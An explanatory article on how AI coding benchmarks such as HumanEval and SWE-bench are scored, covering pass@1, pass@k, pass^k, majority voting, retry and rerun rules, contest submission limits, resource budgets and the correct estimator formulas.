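# Pass@k, sampling budgets and scoring rules in tests of AI coding ability

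## What a coding score is made of

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks with an automatic method of grading the answers. AI companies and researchers use benchmarks to measure how well a language model, an AI system that produces text and code, can write software. They usually publish the result as a single percentage, which depends on both the model and the evaluator's rules. The evaluator decides how many times the model may try each task, what feedback it gets between tries, how to choose one answer from several, and which tests an answer must pass. Two evaluators who set these rules differently can publish very different percentages for the same model.

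### One task from prompt to score

In one task from HumanEval, a benchmark OpenAI released in 2021, the model must write a Python function that takes a list of whole numbers and returns the sum of the odd numbers in even positions. The model receives the function's opening line and a short description with three worked examples. In one example, the list 5, 8, 7, 1 gives 12, because Python counts positions from zero, so 5 is in position 0 and 7 is in position 2.

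The model writes the rest of the function. A grading program then runs the function on several inputs and compares each output with the correct one. The answer passes only if all of them match, with no partial credit. The evaluator does the same for every task in the benchmark and averages the results, so a model that passes 82 of HumanEval's 164 tasks scores 50%.

An attempt is one try at a task, from a fresh start to a final submission. Visible tests are tests the model may read or run before it submits, such as the worked examples in the task description. The grading program uses hidden tests, which the model cannot see while it works.

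In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), Chen, Tworek and colleagues introduced HumanEval to measure Codex, a model OpenAI had trained on public code from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share their projects. They wrote the problems by hand because GitHub already held solutions to many published ones. More than ten public repositories contained solutions to problems from the programming contest site Codeforces. Each HumanEval problem has an average of 7.7 tests. The researchers compared some of the problems to simple software interview questions.

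Chen and colleagues graded code by running it, which mattered more than the problems they used. Researchers had mostly graded generated code by comparing its text with a reference solution, often with BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences from machine translation. But two programs can do the same thing with almost no lines in common, and one wrong character can break a program that otherwise matches the reference. Chen and colleagues found that wrong programs often got higher BLEU scores than right ones.

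Codex solved 28.8% of the HumanEval problems with one attempt at each. When the researchers allowed 100 attempts and counted a problem as solved if any of them passed, the figure rose to 70.2%. Both scores are now out of date, but HumanEval is still in use. In a test described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), an AI agent gets five hours to train a small model to do better on a set of tests that includes HumanEval.

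### From single functions to whole repositories

Professional programmers spend much of their time changing existing software, but HumanEval has no tasks of that kind. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the tasks in *SWE-bench* from real repairs. They collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 popular Python repositories (a repository is the full set of files in a software project). They selected the accepted changes that resolved a reported issue and touched the project's tests. Then they ran those tests and kept only the cases where at least one test failed before the repair and passed after it, which left 2,294 tasks.

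In each task, the model receives the text of an issue and the codebase as it stood before a human programmer fixed it. The codebases average 438,000 lines, of which the human repair changed about 33. The grader applies the model's change and runs two groups of hidden tests. The tests in the first group failed on the old code and passed after the human repair. The second group checks that the rest of the software still works. The model's change must pass every test in both groups. Claude 2, the best model of 2023, did this in 1.96% of the tasks.

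OpenAI and a group of software engineers screened part of this collection in 2024 and published 500 tasks as SWE-bench Verified, and its scores became the standard ones to report in model announcements. The best score had reached 80.9% by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The company stopped reporting the score because, it says, many tests rejected correct solutions and models had seen some of the answers in training. The survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) lists a growing number of successors, including ones with tasks that use other programming languages, include images or take much longer.

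The way models work on the tasks changed along with the tasks themselves. In the 2023 experiments, a search program picked files that looked relevant and pasted them into the prompt, and the model wrote its change in one go. Evaluators now mostly test agents. An agent is a model working in a loop, in which it opens a file or runs a command, reads the result, and decides on the next step. The scaffold is the software that gives the model tools and manages this loop. A run is one attempt by an agent, including all its tool use (papers also use "rollout" or "trajectory").

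A scaffold can change a score substantially. OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card*, from January 2025, reports that the model scored 61% on SWE-bench Verified with an internal scaffold built for editing and debugging files, and 39% with a public scaffold named Agentless. OpenAI tested slightly different versions of the model in the two settings, so the scaffold may not account for the whole 22-point gap, but the small difference between versions seems unlikely to explain most of it.

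### Why the same model gives different answers

A language model writes in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one at random, weighted by these probabilities. The temperature setting controls how strongly the choice favours likely tokens. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token, and *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) says that generation should then, in theory, be deterministic. At higher temperatures unlikely tokens turn up more often, so the answers vary more.

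Whether variety helps depends on the scoring rule. Chen and colleagues got the best results from one of their smaller models at temperature 0.2 when they allowed a single attempt and at 0.8 when they allowed 100. With 100 attempts and credit for any success, a strange answer that fails doesn't lower the score.

In practice, a model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0. Servers process many requests together, and differences in how they group requests and round numbers can shift the probabilities slightly, enough to change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. *WatchPoint* (2026) accidentally measured this effect by running the same model twice at temperature 0 on 980 web development tasks, under conditions that should have produced the same first attempts. On 113 tasks (11.5%), one run passed and the other failed.

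Repeated runs can diverge more when the model is acting as an agent. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes how one different token can lead to a different search command, which returns different text that the model then reads for the rest of the run. Tool results can also vary on their own, because a webpage changes or a request times out. An evaluator can fix the random seed for token sampling but can't control these changes in the tools that way.

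For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified. Two of these runs, by the same model at temperature 0 on an issue in the web framework Django, split after 93 identical tokens. In one run, the model wrote that it would search for a particular class, and in the other, that it would check the Django source code. In the first run, it went straight to a single file, inserted the new code in the wrong place and broke the file. In the second, it searched the whole directory, found the right place and passed.

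Differences like this do not fully cancel out over a benchmark. When Bjarnason and colleagues ran a 500-task test ten times for each combination of model, scaffold and temperature, the best and worst runs of each combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. A two-point gain measured with one attempt per task may therefore be luck. Some newer benchmarks include repeated attempts. According to *DeltaSelect* (2026), the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard requires at least five attempts per task, and DeepSWE uses four.

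### Four scores from five answers

With several attempts at each task in hand, the evaluator has to turn them into one number. Four ways of doing so are common:

- pass@1 is the probability that a single attempt at a task succeeds, averaged over all tasks.
- pass@k is the average probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds.
- pass^k, pronounced "pass hat k", is the average probability that all k attempts at a task succeed.
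- Majority vote, or cons@k (for "consensus"), grades only the most common answer among k attempts.

Suppose a model makes five attempts at the HumanEval task of adding up the odd numbers in even positions of a list, and one hidden test uses the list 1, 2, 4, 5, 9. Positions are counted from zero, so the correct output is 1 + 9 = 10. The five programs are invented, but their mistakes are typical.

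| Attempt | What the program does | Output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adds the odd numbers in even positions | 10 | Pass |
| 2 | Counts positions from one instead of zero | 5 | Fail |
| 3 | Does the same as attempt 1 in different code | 10 | Pass |
| 4 | Adds every odd number, wherever it sits | 15 | Fail |
| 5 | Adds every number in an even position, odd or not | 14 | Fail |

Two of the five attempts pass, so pass@1 on this task is 40%. At least one passes, so pass@5 is 100%. Not all of them pass, so pass^5 is 0%. Majority vote also gives 100%, because the most common output, 10, is correct. If attempts 4 and 5 had also counted positions from one, three programs would have returned 5 and the vote would have chosen a wrong program. The majority-vote score would then have been 0%, and the other three scores would not have changed.

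Voting on programs takes an extra step, because two correct programs rarely match as text. A common solution, which *Semantic Voting* (2026) traces back to the HumanEval paper, is to run all the candidates on the same inputs and group those with identical outputs. *Majority Voting for Code Generation* (2026) instead picks the program that agrees most with the others across the inputs, so two programs that differ on one rare case still count as mostly agreeing. Neither method needs the correct outputs, whereas the 100% for pass@5 is useful only to someone who can tell which of the five programs works.

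pass^k came later than pass@k, and from outside programming. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, were testing customer service agents, which have to handle the same kind of request correctly every time. They saw pass@k as a measure of whether an agent can discover a solution when good tests are at hand to recognise it, and wanted a measure of consistency to set against it. The model GPT-4o completed about 61% of their retail tasks on a single attempt. The chance that it would complete the same task eight times out of eight was about 25%.

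Coding agents show gaps of similar size. One of the agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, the model DeepSWE-preview in the R2E-Gym scaffold, had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. From the same runs, someone could truthfully report either that the agent solves more than half the tasks or that it reliably solves fewer than one in six, depending on whether they wanted to promote or criticize it.

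Stronger models narrow some of these gaps. *Benchmarking the Quantum Leap* (2026) compared 15 models on code for quantum computers. The strongest gained at most about 6 points from pass@1 to pass@5, while models specialised in quantum code gained up to 38. The gap between succeeding once and succeeding every time seems harder to close. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) put simple questions, none of them programming tasks, to 18 recent models. The top five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single attempt. When the researchers grouped each question with three close variants and required four correct answers out of four on all four questions, the average for those five models fell to 85.8%. That is stricter than ordinary pass^4, since it takes 16 correct answers in a row, but most people can answer the questions in about a minute.

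### Coding scores as evidence about autonomy

Besides using coding scores in advertising, developers have cited them when judging whether a model could do long tasks on its own, with no person checking or choosing among its outputs. In the o3-mini system card, OpenAI rated the model "Medium" for autonomy, citing its SWE-bench Verified result as the reason. Under its rules at the time, OpenAI could release a model rated Medium after safety measures, but not one rated High. The company has since used harder tasks. In September 2026 it reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 78.05% on finding and fixing real bugs from the company's own research experiments, and compared that result with an indicative threshold for a High capability to improve AI systems, which the model did not reach.

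In February 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Sonnet 4.6 had narrowly missed a threshold on a coding test. The test checked whether the model could do software engineering tasks that take a person several hours. Anthropic chose 45 hard problems from SWE-bench Verified and set the threshold at solving more than half of them (22.5), averaged over ten trials. The model averaged 21.7.

Other scoring rules would have treated the same ten trials differently. Because the average was 21.7, at least one trial must have solved 22 or more problems. If Anthropic had counted every problem that the model solved at least once, the model would have reached the 23 needed to pass the threshold unless all ten trials succeeded only on the same 22 problems, which is very unlikely given how much agents vary. If the company had counted only the problems solved in all ten trials, the count could not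 have exceeded 21 and might have been far lower. Anthropic described its underlying threshold as the ability to "reliably complete" a majority of such tasks, and an average over trials does not quite measure that either. To decide whether a model passes such a threshold, evaluators first have to settle which of these counts describes what an agent could accomplish with nobody checking its work.

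## Deciding what counts as one attempt

All of these counts depend on what the evaluator treats as a single attempt. Defining an attempt as one try, from a fresh start to a final submission, leaves some cases unclear. If an agent submits an empty file or a server crashes partway through, the evaluator must decide whether the next try is a new attempt or part of the old one. Evaluators decide this differently and often report the results under the same name, pass@1.

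### Four ways to try again

A model can get another go at a task in four ways, which differ mainly in what the agent knows the second time round.

| Kind of retry | What the agent learns from the earlier try | Would it have this in real use? |
|---|---|---|
| Revision within a run | The output of its own commands, including error messages and visible tests | Usually, if it has the same tools and tests |
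| Fresh restart | Nothing, because the evaluator wipes the earlier work | Restarting needs no information, but someone or something must then pick a result |
| Resubmission after a verdict | Whether the hidden tests passed, and sometimes which part failed | Seldom, because few jobs come with a hidden grader that answers at once |
| Rerun after a technical failure | Nothing, if the fault lay outside the agent's work | Restarting needs no information, but someone or something must notice the crash |

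Revising code within a run is a normal part of programming. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that o3 often writes a slow, simple program alongside its fast one and compares their outputs before submitting anything. This check relies only on the model's own work, so there is no good reason to count each correction as an attempt. Visible tests need more care, because a repository usually has tests for its existing features but rarely any for a change that someone has just requested. An evaluator who provides tests of the new feature gives the agent more information than it would have on the job.

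An agent that restarts from scratch keeps nothing from its earlier tries, so it is no more likely to succeed on the fifth than on the first. Averaging the five tries only makes the estimate of its per-task success rate more precise. Restarts raise a score when the evaluator counts the best try or leaves out some of the failed ones.

A resubmission is different because the agent has learned something about the hidden tests from the verdict. Even after a bare "fail", it knows not to trust a program it had considered finished. An agent repairing a company's billing software on its own gets no verdict, and the first sign of a mistake may be a customer's complaint weeks later.

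Rerunning attempts after technical failures can inflate an agent's score if the agent caused some of those failures. In the same paper, when a container (the sealed-off environment in which the agent's code runs) hung or the grading broke down, OpenAI's researchers repeated the run until they had a valid one. This seems reasonable, but it can be hard to tell where a failure came from. A container can hang because of a faulty server or because the agent started a program that never ends. Suppose an agent passes 40 runs out of 100, and ten of its 60 failures are hangs it caused. An evaluator who reruns those ten until they finish will report about 44% (40 out of 90) instead of 40%.

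### OpenAI's rules for SWE-bench Verified

In the o3-mini system card, OpenAI used two rules for the same benchmark. Models in the public Agentless scaffold got five tries at each task. OpenAI averaged the pass rates of only the tries that produced a non-empty patch (a patch is a file of code changes) and called the result pass@1. If all five patches were empty, OpenAI marked the task as a failure. For o3-mini in the internal tool scaffold, it averaged four tries per task and noted that the error rate had no significant effect there.

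If a model returns three empty patches, one patch that fails the hidden tests and one that passes, it has succeeded in one of five tries, or 20%. The Agentless rule leaves empty patches out of the average, so the task scores 50%. With four empty patches and one success, it would score 100%.

The effect on a whole benchmark depends on how often the model returns nothing. For a task on which a share *e* of the tries are empty and a share *p* pass, the plain average is *p*. The Agentless rule gives, on average:

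*p* / (1 − *e*) × (1 − *e*⁵)

The first part is the pass rate among non-empty patches, and the second bracket is the chance that at least one of the five tries is non-empty. If all tasks were equally hard, a model that passes 40% of the time and returns nothing 10% of the time would score 44%. A model that passes 20% of the time and returns nothing 60% of the time would score 46%, even though it is half as likely to succeed on a given try.

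The rule is still defensible, because a simple program can detect an empty patch without seeing any hidden tests, so a scaffold could rerun the model automatically. A system that worked unsupervised, submitted its first non-empty patch and stopped after five tries would have exactly the expected score in the formula. The score therefore describes such a system fairly, but each "attempt" contains up to five tries, and the empty ones should count toward the sampling budget. Readers cannot work out the plain average because the system card does not give the share of empty patches.

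The scores for o3-mini, 39% with Agentless and 61% with the internal tools, came from different averaging rules, different scaffolds and slightly different versions of the model. The Agentless score left out empty patches. That can only raise a score, so it cannot explain why the Agentless score is lower and, if anything, it makes the gap look smaller.

A comparison with o1, an older OpenAI model, is more awkward for the company. OpenAI described o3-mini with tools as the best performer, at 61%, and o1 as the next best, at 48%. But it had tested o1 in Agentless, and in the same setup the launched o3-mini scored 39%, nine points below o1.

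Three months later, OpenAI (2025) kept the same two rules in the *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card*. It used the internal scaffold for o3-mini, o3 and o4-mini, and Agentless for all older models, so a comparison across model generations also compares different rules. The highest score, 71%, came from a "helpful-only" version of o3 without the usual refusals, not from the released model.

Both cards use 477 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, the ones OpenAI had validated on its own infrastructure. This exclusion is safer than dropping empty patches because the company used the same tasks for every model, regardless of their results. Its effect is also limited. A model that scores 61% on 477 tasks has solved about 291, so its score on all 500 would be between 58.2% (if it failed all 23 missing tasks) and 62.8% (if it passed them all).

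In its competitive programming paper, also from early 2025, OpenAI wrote that models get five tries to generate a patch and that a model failing after five counts as incorrect. This probably means failing to produce a patch at all, as in the system cards, but a reader could take it to mean that one correct patch in five tries is enough to solve the task, which is pass@5. Under that reading, the task with three empty patches would score 100%, against 50% under the system-card rule and 20% under a plain average.

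### Resubmission in programming contests

Programming contests publish their resubmission rules in advance. The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students, has six problems worth up to 100 points each. Each problem is divided into subtasks with their own points, usually easier versions of the full problem. Contestants may submit up to 50 programs per problem, see how each one scored, and keep their best result on every subtask. A wrong submission uses up one of the 50 but carries no other penalty.

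OpenAI entered a system named o1-ioi in the 2024 contest under these limits. It generated 10,000 candidate programs for each subtask, submitted up to 50 per problem, and scored 213 points, in the 49th percentile of contestants. Choosing the 50 at random would have scored 156 on average. When the researchers raised the limit to 10,000 submissions per problem, the same model scored 362.14, just above the gold medal threshold of about 360. The score rose because the official grader could now identify the good programs, whereas the system had to find most of them itself when it was limited to 50 submissions.

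A later model, o3, scored 395.64 on the same problems with 50 submissions, which OpenAI selected from 1,024 candidates per problem. The test was retrospective, but it shows that a better model can make up for a tighter submission limit. At IOI 2025, another OpenAI system, also limited to 50 submissions, finished ahead of all but five of the 330 human participants, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad*.

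A system can generate far more programs than the cap allows it to submit. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) ran gpt-oss-120b on the 2025 problems, keeping the 50-submission limit fixed and varying the number of candidates per subtask. The score was 332.27 with 50 candidates and 446.75, enough for gold, with 5,000. Systems held to the same 50 submissions as human contestants can therefore have very different sampling budgets.

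Verdicts can also help a system write better programs. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) divided the 50 submissions into five rounds of ten. After each round, they gave the model its subtask scores and some of its earlier programs, and it wrote up to 200 new candidates. On the 2025 problems, their larger model averaged 343.9 points after the first round and 502.0 after the fifth.

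Not all of those 158 points come from feedback, since the later rounds also added 40 submissions. As a rough comparison, the same model scored 505 when they graded 200 independent programs per problem and kept the best score on each subtask. Fifty submissions with feedback therefore scored about as well as 200 without it, although the system had picked the 50 from up to 1,000 candidates.

The team at NVIDIA ran an adapted version of this system during IOI 2026. It scored 535.4 out of 600, while the best human contestant scored 498.27. The organisers did not supervise the run or include it in the official rankings, but the team kept to the contest's time and submission limits. The researchers called it a "single live attempt", which is accurate for the system as a whole, but that attempt included up to 50 graded submissions per problem and many more programs that were never submitted. Five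 later repeats with the standard version of the system scored between 495.0 and 545.8, so at least one scored lower than the best human.

In the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), for university teams, a program either passes every hidden test or fails. Each wrong submission on a problem that the team later solves adds 20 minutes to the team's time, which only breaks ties between teams that solved the same number of problems.

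An OpenAI system solved all 12 problems at the 2025 ICPC World Finals. Mostafa Rohaninejad of OpenAI said, in a statement Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, that the system's first answer was correct on 11 problems and that it solved the hardest on its ninth submission. If only first submissions counted, it would have scored 11, the same as the best human team scored with resubmissions allowed. Google's Gemini solved ten. Lin and Cheng (2025), in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*, give its combined time as 677 minutes but do not say how many submissions it made.

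Other developers have tested models on the contest problems afterwards with far looser limits. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) also reports ten of the 12 ICPC problems solved, eight of them "within only 100 submissions". A team that solved a problem on its hundredth submission would receive 33 hours of penalty time in a five-hour contest. For the IOI, the paper reports allowing up to 50 rounds of generating and submitting per subtask. The official cap of 50 submissions applies to a whole problem, and the 2025 problems had between two and 12 subtasks each, so two papers about the same contest can both report a limit of 50 but allow very different numbers of submissions per problem.

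Ficek and colleagues found that their larger model gained little from repeated rounds on the ICPC problems, going from 9.0 solved to 9.6 after two rounds and then not improving further. They suggest that a pass-or-fail verdict gives the model less information than subtask scores. That seems plausible, although the remaining problems may also have been too hard for the model whatever feedback it got.

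In 2026, the Japanese contest site AtCoder had an OpenAI agent compete against its human finalists. Under the rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm*, contestants got verdicts during the contest, and each incorrect attempt added a five-minute penalty used only to break ties. The agent solved all five problems for 8,300 points, and the best human scored 4,300. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*, the two hardest problems, worth 2,500 points each, were still unsolved after two hours and multiple attempts. If the agent needed more than one submission for both, a rule that counted only the first would have left it with 3,300 points, less than the best human, who could also resubmit. The rules for a separate contest, in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic*, had no penalty for resubmitting but required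 a wait of at least five minutes.

All these results are achievements under the rules of the contest. They are weaker evidence about an agent working alone, because the contestant can rely on a grader that has the right answer. This weakens the evidence less for the 11 correct first answers at the ICPC than for the ninth submission.

### Limits on tokens, time and steps

Even if an evaluator allows only one submission, with no verdicts and no reruns, the agent can try more than once within the run. It can write a solution, test it, delete everything and start again until the evaluator stops it. A limit on tokens, working time or steps (single actions, such as running a command) therefore also limits the number of attempts, though evaluators seldom present it that way.

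*MiniMax-M3 on DeepSWE* reports an independent test of the model MiniMax-M3 on 113 tasks in June 2026. In each task, an agent has to add a feature to a real software project. The model had one attempt per task, with 90 minutes of working time. The company serving the model sometimes refused requests because too many were arriving at once. The evaluator had the agent retry these requests without losing its work, extended the time limit to 135 minutes to allow for the delays, and later subtracted the waiting time.

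On some tasks the agent used the spare time to keep working. It solved 15 tasks (13.3%) within 90 minutes of work and four more after that, or 19 in total (16.8%). Both figures are pass@1 from the same runs. The evaluator treated the lower one as the main result because published scores on the benchmark use the 90-minute limit. Counting the four later solutions increases the number of solved tasks by more than a quarter, but it does not change the model's place in the published ranking, where the neighbouring models have 18% and 10%.

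In the same runs, the agent failed 94 tasks even with the extra time. For 35 of them, its final program passed at least 90% of the tests for the new feature. If the agent could have seen which tests failed and submitted again, it would probably have fixed some of those programs.

The same time limit can also allow different amounts of work, depending on the hardware. An agent that runs a project's tests after every change would get through fewer changes on a slower machine. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, by CAIS (the Center for AI Safety), reports both the time limit and the hardware for its tests of models on 731 repair tasks. Each agent had 100 minutes, eight processors and 16 gigabytes of memory per task.

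Time limits are weaker still when a system can work in parallel. For the live contest run, Ficek and colleagues used up to 760 graphics processors at once. They also stored the model's numbers at lower precision and changed other settings to speed it up. Together these changes made it 3.7 times faster but cut its single-try score on the 2025 problems from 59.4% to 52.8%. With five hours and 50 submissions per problem, they deliberately chose more candidates over better ones, and a human contestant has no comparable option in the same five hours.

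Models in a comparison can have different token limits. Samadi and colleagues let gpt-oss-120b write up to 120,000 tokens per solution and DeepSeek-R1-0528 up to 64,000, because they set each limit to what the model's design could handle. This is a sensible way to find the most each model can do, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to know which model solves more problems with the same budget.

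### Attempt rules to fix before testing

An evaluator can settle most of these questions in a page of rules, and should write them before seeing any results, because nearly all of the choices above are harder to judge impartially once the evaluator knows which model they favour.

- Start each attempt from a clean copy of the task, with no files, notes or messages from earlier attempts.
- List the tools and visible tests that the agent may use, and leave out any that it would not have in the real job.
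- Accept one submission per attempt and return no verdict. If the question calls for resubmissions, fix their number, state what each verdict reveals, and publish the score after the first submission as well.
- Count an empty or unreadable submission as a failure. If the scaffold automatically asks again, make that part of the scaffold, charge the extra tokens and time to the attempt, and publish how often it happened.
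- Write down which technical faults justify a rerun, such as a server outage, and have someone who has not seen the grade decide each case. Hangs and crashes that the agent caused are failures. Set a maximum number of reruns and report how many there were.
- Choose the tasks before testing and use the same ones for every model. If some tasks cannot run, give their number.
- Set limits on tokens, working time, steps and parallel copies of the model, and name the hardware. Say whether waiting for a busy server counts as working time.
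- Decide what happens when an agent reaches a limit. The grader can test whatever code is there or record a failure, and the two will give different scores for an agent that finished the repair but was still checking it.

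## Calculating pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

Under rules like these, each task produces two counts: *n*, the number of attempts, and *c*, the number that passed. Pass@1 for the task is *c*/*n*. Pass@k and pass^k take a little more arithmetic, which evaluators can easily get wrong.

### The standard formulas

If an agent makes ten attempts at a task and passes three times, its estimated pass@5 is the fraction of all possible groups of five attempts that contain at least one pass. There are 252 possible groups. Of these, 21 contain no passes, because that is the number of ways to choose five of the seven failed attempts. The other 231 contain at least one pass, so the estimate is 231/252, or about 0.917.

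Chen and colleagues put this calculation into a formula, where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*:

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

For pass^k, the evaluator counts the groups that contain only successes:

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

In the example, pass^2 is 3/45, or 0.067, and pass^5 is 0 because there are only three successes. When *k* is 1, both formulas give *c*/*n*. The benchmark score for each metric is its average over all tasks.

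The formulas are unbiased, meaning that if the evaluator repeated the test many times, the estimates would average to the true value. Chen and colleagues prove this algebraically for pass@k, but it also follows from a simpler argument. Any five attempts picked without looking at their results are a fair sample, so the chance that they include a success is exactly the true pass@5. Averaging over all 252 groups of five leaves the expected value unchanged and gives a steadier estimate than a single group would.

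For HumanEval, Chen and colleagues made 200 attempts per problem to estimate pass@k for *k* up to 100. The number of possible groups of *k* attempts then becomes too large for ordinary computer arithmetic, so their program multiplies a series of fractions instead. In the example, the chance of drawing five failures in a row without replacement is 7/10 × 6/9 × 5/8 × 4/7 × 3/6 = 1/12, so pass@5 is again 1 − 1/12, or 0.917.

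### A shortcut that gives the wrong answer

Using the observed success rate of 0.3 to calculate 1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵ gives 0.832, which is 8.5 percentage points below the result of the standard formula. This shortcut multiplies 7/10 by itself five times, as if each attempt were returned to the pool before the next draw. The same failure can then be drawn more than once, and a repeated failure adds no new chance of success.

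The bias is easiest to see in a very small test. Suppose an agent has a true success rate of 50% on a task, so its true pass@2 is 75%, and the evaluator runs two attempts.

| Successes | Chance of this result | Standard formula | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 75% |
| 2 | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| Average | | 75% | 62.5% |

More attempts reduce the error, but Chen and colleagues found that some remains even when *n* is more than five times *k*. An evaluator who used the shortcut and ran more attempts would therefore tend to report a higher score for the same model.

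Milletarì and Kundu (2026) point out in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that the matching shortcut for pass^k, (*c*/*n*)^*k*, has the opposite error: its estimates are too high on average. In the two-attempt test, it averages 37.5%, while the true pass^2 is 25%. Together, the two shortcuts make an agent look more consistent than it is and less able to succeed with retries.

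Neither standard formula works when *k* is larger than *n*, because a group of five, for example, can't be drawn from three attempts. The pass@k formula gives 1 whenever fewer than *k* attempts failed, since every group of *k* must then contain a success. A program that applies this rule without first checking that *n* is at least *k* would report a pass@5 of 100% for an agent that failed all three of its attempts.

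### Counting test cases as attempts

A worse mistake is to use the right formula with the wrong counts. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes evaluators who run an agent once, then set *n* to the number of hidden tests and *c* to the number of tests passed. A program that passes four out of ten tests gets a "pass@5" of 0.976, and one that passes two out of five gets 1.000. Both programs failed the task, so the correct counts for each are *n* = 1 and *c* = 0, and one attempt is too few to calculate pass@5.

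Test cases should not be counted as separate attempts, because they all run the same program. One bug can make many tests fail, and passing several easy tests is not the same as solving the task several times. Counting tests as attempts also makes the score depend on how many tests the benchmark happens to include.

In a simulation with three invented agents, the mistaken pass@5 averaged 0.966, while the correct pass@5 averaged 0.042. The simulation can show how large the error may be, but not how often evaluators make it. The researchers also ran a real agent once on each of five SWE-bench Verified tasks. It passed 80% of the hidden tests on average and solved one of the five tasks.

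Jiang and colleagues call the correctly calculated score "reliability@k". The name is unfortunate because the score is ordinary pass@k, which goes up as the agent gets more tries, so an agent that fails four times in five can have a high reliability@5.

### Two agents with the same pass@1

Even a correct average doesn't show how consistently an agent solves each task. If agent A always solves half the tasks in a benchmark and never solves the rest, it has the same average as agent B, which solves each task on half its attempts.

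| | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass^10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Agent B | 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |

Allowing ten attempts per task doesn't raise agent A's score. Agent B fails all ten attempts on only one task in 1,024, and succeeds on all ten equally rarely. A user who knew in advance which tasks agent A can do could safely let it do those unsupervised, but there is no such set of tasks for agent B.

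The table also shows why the evaluator has to calculate pass@k for each task before averaging. Using the overall pass@1 of 50% as *p* in 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰ gives 99.9% for both agents, which is correct for B but 50 points too high for A.

Real agents fall somewhere between agents A and B. DeepSWE-preview had a pass@1 of 34.4% in the R2E-Gym scaffold, and Bjarnason and colleagues measured its pass@5 at 52.9% and its pass^5 at 15.5%. In a typical set of five runs, it solved 15.5% of the tasks every time, failed 47.1% every time, and got mixed results on the remaining 37.4%. If it had the same success rate on every task, like agent B, its pass@5 would have been 87.9% and its pass^5 0.5%. If it had resembled agent A, both would have been 34.4%.

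Devstral-2, a stronger model run in a simpler scaffold called nano-agent, had a pass@1 of 63.5%, a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%. It therefore solved 27.1% of the tasks in some attempts but not others.

Training can raise pass@1 while barely changing pass@k at larger values of k. Milletarì and Kundu compared the model Qwen-3.8-27b before and after extra training on about 500 tasks from business workflows such as booking and banking support. Its pass@1 rose in all five areas, by 3.9 to 14.5 points. But at pass@5 the difference was no longer statistically significant, and at pass@20 the two versions were almost indistinguishable. The training seems to have made the model more consistent at tasks it could already do sometimes, rather than able to do many new ones.

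### How pass@k grows with more attempts

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller selection of SWE-bench tasks. The model solved 15.9% of the tasks with one attempt and 56% with 250, which beat the best single-attempt score of any system at the time, 43%. Across several models and types of task, the researchers often found that each tenfold increase in attempts added a similar number of percentage points. Some gains at large *k* can come from wrong programs that pass the hidden tests.

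This steady growth is a little surprising, because the chance that every attempt fails shrinks much faster on any single task. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) traces it to the mix of tasks, particularly the long tail that the model very rarely solves. For example, an invented benchmark could have four equal groups of tasks, with success rates of 50%, 5%, 0.5% and 0.05%.

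| Success rate per attempt | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 | pass@1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 5% | 40.1% | 99.4% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39.4% | 99.3% |
| 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39.4% |
| All tasks | 13.9% | 36.4% | 60.9% | 84.7% |

Each tenfold increase in attempts per task lets the model solve more tasks and adds 22 to 25 points. Later gains require more attempts, with the last 24 points taking 900 extra attempts per task.

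Recent agents also solve more tasks when given extra attempts. In *CUA-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of visual software engineering, GPT-6 Astra solved 11 of 29 game tasks on its first attempt (37.9%), 17 within two attempts (58.6%) and 18 within three (62.1%).

Part of this rise comes from a poor first attempt. The agent solved ten tasks all three times and eight more once or twice, so its average success rate across the three attempts must have been between 43.7% and 51.7%. The standard formula uses that average as pass@1, rather than the first attempt's score, which reduces the gain from two extra attempts from 24 points to between 10 and 18.

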